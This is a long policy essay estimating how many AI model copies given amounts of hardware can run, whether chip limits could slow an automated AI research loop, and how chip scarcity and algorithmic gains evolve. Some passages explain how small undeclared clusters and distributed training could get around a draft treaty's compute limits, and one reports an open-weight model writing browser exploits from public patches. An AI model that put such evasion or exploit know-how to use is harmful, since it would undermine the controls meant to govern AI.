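The number of tokens in a workday affects all these counts, and nobody knows it well. Epoch AI got its figure by multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight. A forum post on electricity use, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, argues that this may be too low for work that cannot be split up, since an agent on a long task has to plan, check its work, recover from mistakes and keep track of more context.

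The same post has a newer estimate, based on examples of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 building financial models and analyzing company earnings. Eight hours of such work cost roughly $7 to $30, or 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. Most of these tokens are input that the model reads again at each step, and reading from a cache takes little compute, so the gap between this estimate and Epoch AI's 0.8 to 8 million tokens is smaller than it looks. The examples are also office work that divides easily into parts. For harder work, the post allows for up to about 100 million tokens.

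If developers make models more capable by having them think for longer, each copy will need more chips. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* calculates that a model needing 100 times the compute per task can do only 1 percent as many tasks at once. That would greatly reduce some well-known predictions of how many copies could run. Holden Karnofsky, whose argument *Scaling inference* discusses, wrote that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. Dividing by 100 leaves several million, which is still a lot of workers, but thieves who stole such a model would need far more hardware to use it. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later technical report, more cautiously predicts that stolen weights will become only somewhat less valuable.

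The cost of any fixed level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. So the best models may need more chips per copy while last year's models need fewer.

### One rack of chips

A single GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 illustrates what this means for a small group. The following is calculated from the figures above, and nobody has measured it.

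A rack that runs day and night at 400,000 tokens per second writes about 35 billion tokens a day. If a human workday takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, the rack matches roughly 4,000 to 43,000 workers. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, output falls to about 10,000 tokens per second, and the rack matches roughly 100 to 1,100 workers.

Several assumptions go into this. Every copy has to have something useful to do at all hours. The workday figure comes from GPT-5 on software tasks, and Kimi K2.6 may need more tokens or fewer. The calculation treats all of those tokens as output, and it assumes that every attempt succeeds. Here is what happens when some of these assumptions change one at a time:

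| Change to the calculation | Workers per rack, short inputs | Workers per rack, long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,000 to 43,000 | 100 to 1,100 |
| The chips are busy half the time | 2,000 to 22,000 | 50 to 540 |
| Half of the attempts fail | 2,000 to 22,000 | 50 to 540 |
| The model is Kimi K3 | 1,300 to 13,000 | 30 to 330 |
| The rack writes 18,000 tokens per second on short inputs | 200 to 2,000 | 5 to 50 |
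| A workday takes 7 to 30 million tokens, input included | 10,000 to 44,000 | 4,000 to 16,000 |

(Kimi K3 uses about three times as many weights per token, and the calculation supposes that the rest of the work grows in step. The row for 18,000 tokens per second supposes the same 40-fold fall on long inputs.)

In the last row, which counts input as part of the work, long inputs hardly seem to matter, because a rack that writes only 10,000 tokens per second also reads 1.3 million. Agents do most of their work by reading, so this row may be closest to how they are used today. But if several of the unfavorable assumptions hold together, a rack could match fewer than ten people.

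METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and experienced staff would be quicker. Agents also did worse when the tasks were messier or when people judged the work as a whole.

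Better models have not fully closed this gap. In November 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. The several thousand copies running on the rack are closer to fast temporary workers who are excellent at some things and all make the same mistakes than to capable colleagues.

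Adding more copies may not help for long, either. METR measured how much an agent can usefully spend on an open-ended research problem before paying for human work becomes better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the limit was a few thousand dollars at most, on a problem where people had put in work worth about $250,000. The newest model METR tested was Claude Opus 4.8, and later models waste less effort, so the limit has probably changed.

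### What the numbers mean for a limit on chips

For a large AI company, the number of chips is a very loose limit on labor. According to Epoch AI, all the frontier AI companies together had around 10,000 employees in 2025. The low end of its estimate for OpenAI alone is 400,000 digital workers, about 40 times as many. A government would have to take away nearly all of such a company's chips to reduce its work, on tasks that AI can handle, to what its own staff could do.

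The number of AI workers a small group could run depends on how many chips the government lets it keep. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them. Sixteen H100s have about a tenth of the memory speed of a GB200 rack and about a twentieth of its calculating speed, partly because they cannot calculate in the four-bit format. Kimi K2.6 fits easily in their memory. Scaling down the estimate for the rack gives roughly 200 to 4,000 workers on short inputs and 5 to 100 on long ones. These figures are probably too high, since the H100s also have slower connections between them. The treaty's limit was meant to stop people from training dangerous models, and it would still let a small group run the equivalent of a small company.

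A government that wanted to limit AI labor would therefore have to control much smaller amounts of hardware than one that wanted to limit training. Capping the memory and memory speed of undeclared machines would limit long, complicated projects more than capping their calculating speed, because those projects fill the KV cache.

Dean allows $50,000 for each chip of this generation, including its share of the server, so a rack of 72 chips costs about $3.6 million. For the same money, the American military could train 7 to 16 cyber operators, according to figures GAO collected, and the training would take one to three years. The rack can start work once the weights are loaded. Even if it ran only 100 workers, it would be cheaper for any part of an operator's job that a model can do, and the owner can load a better model onto the same chips when one comes out.

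## Whether research still waits for chips when researchers can be copied

Better algorithms gradually make any cap on chips less restrictive, and the process could reinforce itself if copies of a model take over the research that finds those algorithms. When the copies find a better method, the same chips can run more copies, and the larger group finds the next method sooner. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that such a loop could greatly speed up AI progress without any new hardware.

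AI research may still have to wait for chips when researchers can be copied, mainly because it takes experiments as well as thinking. Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works. They have to train a model with it and measure the result, which uses chips that all the copies would have to share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training of its models only 10 percent.

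### Thinking and experiments in one formula

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two ingredients:

Y = (aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is research output, or how fast AI methods improve. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is research labor by people or copies of a model. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The important number is s, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If s is 0, extra thinking cannot make up for a missing experiment at all, and as s rises, it can do so more easily.

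Set K, L and Y to 1 for today's levels, and suppose that a = 0.5 and s = 0.5. Then r = −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

Doubling the number of researchers raises output by a third. With ten times as many researchers as today, output is 1.82 times today's, and with a hundred times as many it is 1.98 times. As L grows, the term 0.5/L shrinks toward zero and output approaches 2K. Unlimited researchers would therefore at most double the pace of research, and a government that removed half the chips used for experiments would halve that maximum.

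The ceiling rises quickly as s approaches 1 and disappears at s = 1. The formula is undefined there because r is 0, but it approaches Y = Kᵃ × L¹⁻ᵃ. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, output equals the square root of L, which grows without limit as L increases. The table gives output for several values of s, with a = 0.5 and the same chips.

| Researchers, compared with today | s = 0.5 | s = 0.83 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
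|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

In the first row, with ten times the research labor, the columns differ by little more than a factor of two. A modest speedup today is therefore consistent with almost any value of s, which makes the matter hard to settle soon.

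A cap on chips limits L as well as K, since copies need chips too, but the loop of better algorithms and more copies would loosen it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this loop would run away, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers. They write the rate at which algorithms improve as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.

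If s is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which is possible according to earlier research. If s is exactly 1, the condition is φ + (1 − a)λ > 1. If s is below 1, research output is capped however many copies there are, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. Ideas would then be getting easier to find so fast that a fixed staff of human researchers would set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so whether progress explodes in their model depends almost entirely on whether s is above or below 1.

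### One set of data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate s from the way AI companies spend money. A company that wants its research done cheaply will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, and how far it shifts depends on how well one replaces the other:

ln(K/L) = s × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the salary of a researcher and p is the price of compute. Suppose salaries double relative to the price of compute. If s is 0, the company keeps the same compute per researcher. If s is 1, it doubles it.

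The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek over parts of 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Salaries come from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. The price of compute is what cloud providers charged to rent the chips each company was probably using. Research compute is the weakest figure, because Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of each company's training compute in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

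The first version of the model measures K as the number of calculations and gives s = 2.58. At that value, if salaries double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher, so thinking and chips replace each other easily. The second version measures K as the number of near-frontier experiments, those about as large as the company's own training runs. If a company has ten times the chips but its models take ten times the compute, it can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gives s = −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

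The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same spending. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If the price of compute is measured per calculation, it fell sharply relative to salaries, and companies that bought more because of the lower price were substituting compute for labor. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, so they apparently couldn't do without it.

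Neither estimate deserves much weight. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their first estimate falls to 1.49 when they use only the years from 2020 on, with a margin of error that easily includes 1, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1. In practice this would hardly matter, since the ceiling at 0.89 is about 300 times today's pace if a = 0.5. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive.

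### Getting more out of each experiment

Epoch AI had earlier argued from other industries, such as American manufacturing, where s for workers and machinery is about 0.7. If the same value held for AI research, it would limit research to roughly six times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that factories are a poor guide, because such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of workers to machines varied by about a factor of two, and applying them to AI means extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure only the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its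 best one.

Its more important reply is that the number of experiments can grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. Researchers with plenty of time to think could choose experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early, and test ideas on small models, then extrapolate to large ones. When they make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of model ability.

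A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Forethought points out that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. That seems a good reason to doubt Whitfill and Wu's estimate near 0.

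Forethought guesses that s lies between 0.83 and 1, so chips would hold research back only in the later stages of an explosion. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year without more hardware.

Most of these savings would leave s unchanged, because they don't make thinking and experiments more interchangeable. They raise q, how much researchers learn from a given amount of compute, and the formula then uses qK in place of K. In the worked case the ceiling becomes 2qK, so doubling q raises it as much as doubling the chips would. For a government relying on chips as a brake, a rising q is as much of a problem as a high s, at least until researchers run out of ways to raise q.

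Small experiments can also mislead researchers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones otherwise, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Researchers limited to small experiments might have passed it over. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives another example, mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token, as Kimi K3 does. Such cases also make the historical record hard to interpret. Compute and algorithms improved together, so some of the gains credited to clever research may have depended on more chips.

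### AI models choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured something close to q by testing how well AI models choose experiments and learn from them. They wrote eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resistant to manipulation. In each attempt, the model under test described an experiment, a second AI model wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, and the first model read the results and chose the next experiment. The tested model had 40 hours of chip time and could think as much as it liked within five days. Every attempt used the same second model, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

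Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. They compared models with the best human attempt on each problem. If that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

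Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much chip time they used, has doubled about every 15 months.

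In the worked case, q = 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. That would be a large change from one generation of models, but the figure may not apply to a whole company's research. Each attempt had one chip and ran one experiment at a time. Doubling efficiency meant reaching the same score in half the time on that chip, which does not show that a laboratory could do the same research with half its chips. The problems also came with quick, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

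The models also kept close to known methods. An AI reviewer checked 540 of their final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems and the 40-hour limit may explain this as much as the models do.

One part of the study comes closer to measuring s. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 with different amounts of thinking, and the more it thought, the less chip time it needed for the same result. In the most extreme version, it had to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient as its ordinary best setting but cost 53 percent more in total. The interval around 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance. Still, the trend across all the settings suggests that extra thinking can replace some experiments, which is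 evidence against s = 0 on small problems. To find out whether s is above 1, somebody would have to keep adding thinking and see whether the savings stop.

Models that could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. If the present trend continues, they would close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030.

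### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have already added a lot of research labor by using AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the tenth who used the most each used at least $23,000 worth.

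These figures show that L is growing. We can't infer s from them, because the supply of chips has been growing too. The same problem affects the count of experiments per researcher in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, from September. The count reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

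The November report includes a survey that comes closer. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. These answers allow a rough calculation with the formula. A team that would give up 40 percent of its people must think that agents make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive. If it would instead give up 30 percent of its compute, then a team with K = 0.7 and L = 1.67 does as well as one with K = 1 and L = 1. With a = 0.5, that requires s to be about 0.54, almost the same as in the worked case. With a = 0.6, it requires about 1.1. This small change in a, whose value nobody has established, changes the result from a tight ceiling to no ceiling, and the survey answers were themselves only guesses.

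Another hint comes from Anthropic, where METR spent three months studying how much AI had sped up research (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In a post on a personal blog, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) reports that overall progress there doubled in speed in the year to October 2026, while staff informally estimated that researchers had become twelve times as productive. With fixed chips and a = 0.5, twelve times the labor should make research 1.8 times as fast if s is 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast if s is 1, so the reported doubling fits s = 0.5 better. But staff may well overestimate their own productivity, the company's chips probably didn't stay fixed, and O'Shei says METR's public report left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

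OpenAI's researchers seem to have more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and within a week the chips allocated to one kind of Astra training fell by 59 percent. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles diminish. This is good evidence that chips limit research today. It also suggests that if a regulator restricts one model, most of the freed chips will go to other models.

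### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much more productive AI research becomes each time models improve, without relying on s. They measure improvement in points on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. They estimate that each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent, and they think the effect is getting stronger.

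Their calculation leaves out improvements in choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn add these and find that the loop could sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the research money still goes to people and more than about 30 percent goes to experiments, the loop does not sustain itself.

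In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates a model of automated research under a range of assumptions, and progress sustains itself in 49 percent of the runs. The model doesn't include a shortage of compute for experiments, which should make an intelligence explosion less likely.

The size of a useful experiment also affects whether a government can hold research back. Each attempt in TasteVal used one H100 for 40 hours. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would permit 16 undeclared H100s, enough for about 3,500 such attempts a year if the models directing them ran elsewhere. If methods found at that scale also work on large models, much AI research could happen outside declared data centers. Methods like the transformer, whose advantage shows mainly at large scale, would still require the big clusters that inspectors can find.

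## How long chips stay scarce

Factories make more AI chips every year, and developers keep finding ways to do the same task with less compute. Both trends weaken the limit that chip supply places on AI, even if copies of a model never do any research. Chips are still scarce in 2026 because demand has grown so fast, but a shortage can last for years while the amount of work a small budget buys keeps rising.

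### What limits the supply

AI chip production has several bottlenecks. TSMC prints the circuits with ASML's lithography machines. Packaging then places the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make this memory in large amounts. According to Epoch AI, packaging and memory limited production in 2025, rather than the supply of processors.

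The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The shortage also affects workstation chips such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and now costs $16,000.

Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia counts power, grid connections, memory and chipmaking among the main limits on supply. Construction is often late. The startup Arcee lost a deal for both money and computing power when its partner's data center fell behind schedule.

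China's experience suggests that these bottlenecks are hard to get around. Export controls keep advanced lithography machines from Chinese manufacturers. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that fewer than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main chipmaker, work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China. Blablová and Rahman expected China to remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

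In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Later figures suggest this was too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by the end of 2025. If Nvidia's share of the total was a little over 60 percent, as Epoch AI reports, the world had about 20 million.

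All these totals are rough. The ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly span about a factor of two, and the database counts chips when they are delivered, before they are in use.

The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million of them were added that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026, or about 33 million, would bring the total to around 53 million by the end of the year. That is 2.7 times the stock a year earlier, close to the 2.6-fold growth in calculating capacity that Epoch AI measured for the year to late 2026. Dean forecast in 2025 that the world would have 100 million H100-equivalents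 by the end of 2027, and at this rate it will have more.

Running models depends on memory speed as well as calculating speed. In May, Epoch AI estimated that calculating speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory speed 4.1-fold. The slower-growing of the two limits capacity in the long run, so Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

### Who goes without

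Epoch AI's estimate that demand grows about tenfold a year rests mainly on token counts from Google and from AI providers as a whole, both of which rose about that fast. Outside developers' use of OpenAI's models grew at a similar pace, from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. At that rate, use would increase ninefold in a year.

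Comparing tenfold with 3.4-fold exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the supply figure is for a model of fixed size, while the demand figure counts tokens from models of every size. Epoch AI thinks smaller, more efficient models may have made the growth in tokens possible.

Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in the year to October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Chips normally lose value with age, but the six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

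AI companies have also rationed their services. OpenAI shut down its video app Sora, partly to free up chips for programming tools and business products. GitHub capped how much the heaviest users of its programming assistant could use it, and they then had to wait or switch to another model, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026).

A shortage holds back poor users more than rich ones. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour cost $2.75 early in 2026 and $4.08 two months later. With $1 million, a group could have rented 41 of these chips around the clock for a year at the old price, but only 28 at the new one. A company with a long contract at the old price would have kept all its chips, and a company that expected to earn more than $4.08 from each hour could have paid the new price.

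Small buyers also get worse terms. The cloud company CoreWeave started asking its smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. Providers want bigger down payments, and some startups have turned to unreliable providers with poor security. San Francisco Compute, a company that looks for spare capacity to rent out, visited one promising data center in rural America and found AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. High prices push small customers toward the providers that regulators are least likely to know about, which makes it harder to control AI through cloud providers.

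The chip shortage affects even the best-paid experts. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, it moved computing power from one of his teams to another project, and he left for OpenAI.

Bank of America's analysts expect demand for CoreWeave's services to exceed supply until at least 2029. But the shortage could end sooner if investors lose confidence. Many data center operators have borrowed heavily to buy chips, and their shares fell sharply in October. If some went bankrupt, their chips would still work, and new owners might rent them out cheaply to anybody.

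### The same ability on smaller machines

In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model that fits on a single gaming chip, scored 74 percent. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI concluded in August 2025 that an RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

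Scores from 2026 point to a similar delay. GPT-5.4 was the first closed model to reach 51 points on an index of many tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched it 3.4 months later, according to the June comparison *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The investor Tunguz reports in *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI* that Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, has since scored 52. A laptop model therefore matched GPT-5.4's score within about nine months. Osman predicted at a conference, in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, but judging by this index, it took less than half that time.

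These scores probably overstate how good small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular tests, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tested more than 20 models that run on local machines. One of the larger ones, GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 72 percent of the questions correctly. If each question went to whichever local model did best on it, the share rose to 88.7 percent, but a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. A frontier model was needed more often for technical questions that required a lot of reasoning.

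Switching to a smaller model also saves much more memory than calculation. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, 28 times as many as Qwen3.8-27B. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.2 needs five H100s just to load, whereas Qwen3.8-27B takes up less than half the memory of one RTX 5090. But models as large as GLM-5.2 generally use only a small part of their weights for each token. Tunguz adds that small models have memorized less and need to reason for longer to make up for it. A group that switches to the small model can therefore do without a server, but it can't necessarily run 28 times as many copies on the same chips.

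### How many more copies each year

The number of AI copies with a given ability can grow each year by a factor equal to the growth in computing capacity times the gain from better methods. Epoch AI's 3.4-fold figure for capacity growth already includes better chips, so the gain from methods must exclude them to avoid double counting.

Prices are a poor measure of that gain. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of the fall comes from better chips and part from companies accepting lower profits. In *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at openly licensed models, where profits are probably thin because many companies can offer the same model. The prices of those models fell significantly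 more slowly.

A cautious estimate is that methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use for training. A high estimate starts from the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of ability. Dean attributed about 1.35-fold of the yearly growth in computing power to better chips. Dividing 13 by 1.35 to remove the effect of better chips leaves just under 10-fold a year, though some of that still comes from lower profits rather than better methods.

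| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in copies worldwide, one year | Growth in copies worldwide, three years | Growth in copies on the same chips, three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4-fold | 39-fold | none |
| 3-fold | 10-fold | about 1,100-fold | 27-fold |
| 10-fold | 34-fold | about 39,000-fold | 1,000-fold |

The three-year columns assume that both trends continue, though the trend in the bottom row in particular may not. But even under the cautious estimate, the number of AI copies with a given ability running worldwide grows about tenfold each year.

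An H100 costs 60 percent more to rent than a year ago. If methods improved threefold over that year, the same job needs a third of the chip time at 1.6 times the price, so it costs about half as much. A small group with a fixed budget could then do nearly twice as much work of the same quality as a year ago, despite the worst shortage so far. For the shortage alone to stop this growth, rents would have to triple every year to match that rate of improvement.

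### Training without one big site

Better methods also let developers train a model on chips that are far apart. Ordinarily the chips exchange results after every step of training, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in one building. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In their experiments, it cut communication about 500-fold.

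Others have since used similar methods over the ordinary internet. In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines spread over three continents. In March 2026, the Covenant project finished a model with 72 billion weights. Participants needed no approval to join the training, which used about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Covenant's run needed about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about a thousand times as much by Epoch AI's estimate.

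Distributed training is still far from the frontier, but it could get around some of the rules in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. One undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Fifty such clusters working together would need about 15 days if the distance between them didn't slow training, and somewhat longer in practice. Distributed training would also make the slow cables that the treaty would use between chips less effective at preventing training.

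Spreading training across distant sites does not reduce the number of chips a project needs. Fifty clusters would contain 800 H100s, which would have cost about $25 million in 2025, and someone would have to buy them without attracting attention. Distributed training therefore weakens inspections that look for large buildings more than controls on chip sales.

### Abilities that start out expensive

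The estimates above are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest abilities usually cost much more. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was 8 points ahead of the open-weight Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index but cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Some of the price difference is profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half the price, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, charges close to cost. GPT-5.5 would then still be almost four times as expensive to run.

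Agents add to the expense because they call a model many times for one task, often 20 to 100 times, according to a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that must think for so long that each task takes 100 times the usual compute. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, it will fall to the usual level in about four years. If they cut it by a factor of ten, it will take two. Until then, a group with a few chips could attempt the task occasionally but not at scale. That limit gives little protection against an ability that is dangerous even if used only once, such as designing a pathogen.

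Better methods also help the people who have the most chips. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. So the access effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe takes only a few months, but by then the performance effect has given the largest developers something better. A new method that triples the number of copies a chip can run does so for everybody, so OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents still have about 100,000 times as much computing power as an undeclared cluster of 16.

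The largest developers are adding chips faster than the rest of the world. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Both trends keep chips scarce for everyone else.

Still, more developers are reaching any given level of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025.

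### Whether the bar moves

Whether the large developers' lead protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. For some dangers, the level of AI ability an attacker needs stays about the same over time. Better AI does not make the human body more resistant to a new pathogen, so a model good enough to help design one in 2026 will probably still be good enough in 2030, when it will be much cheaper to run. Governments can raise the level needed somewhat, for instance by producing vaccines faster or screening DNA orders, but these measures take years.

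Hacking is different because defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. A model that could break into most web browsers today might be useless against next year's versions. Attackers would then need to keep up with defenders, and a chip shortage could help a large software company that can outbid them.

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. That gives defenders about half a year to find and fix what a new closed model can exploit. They may not have that long, because a published fix shows attackers where the weakness was. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Because the model's weights are public,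 anybody who could rent a few chips could have done the same.

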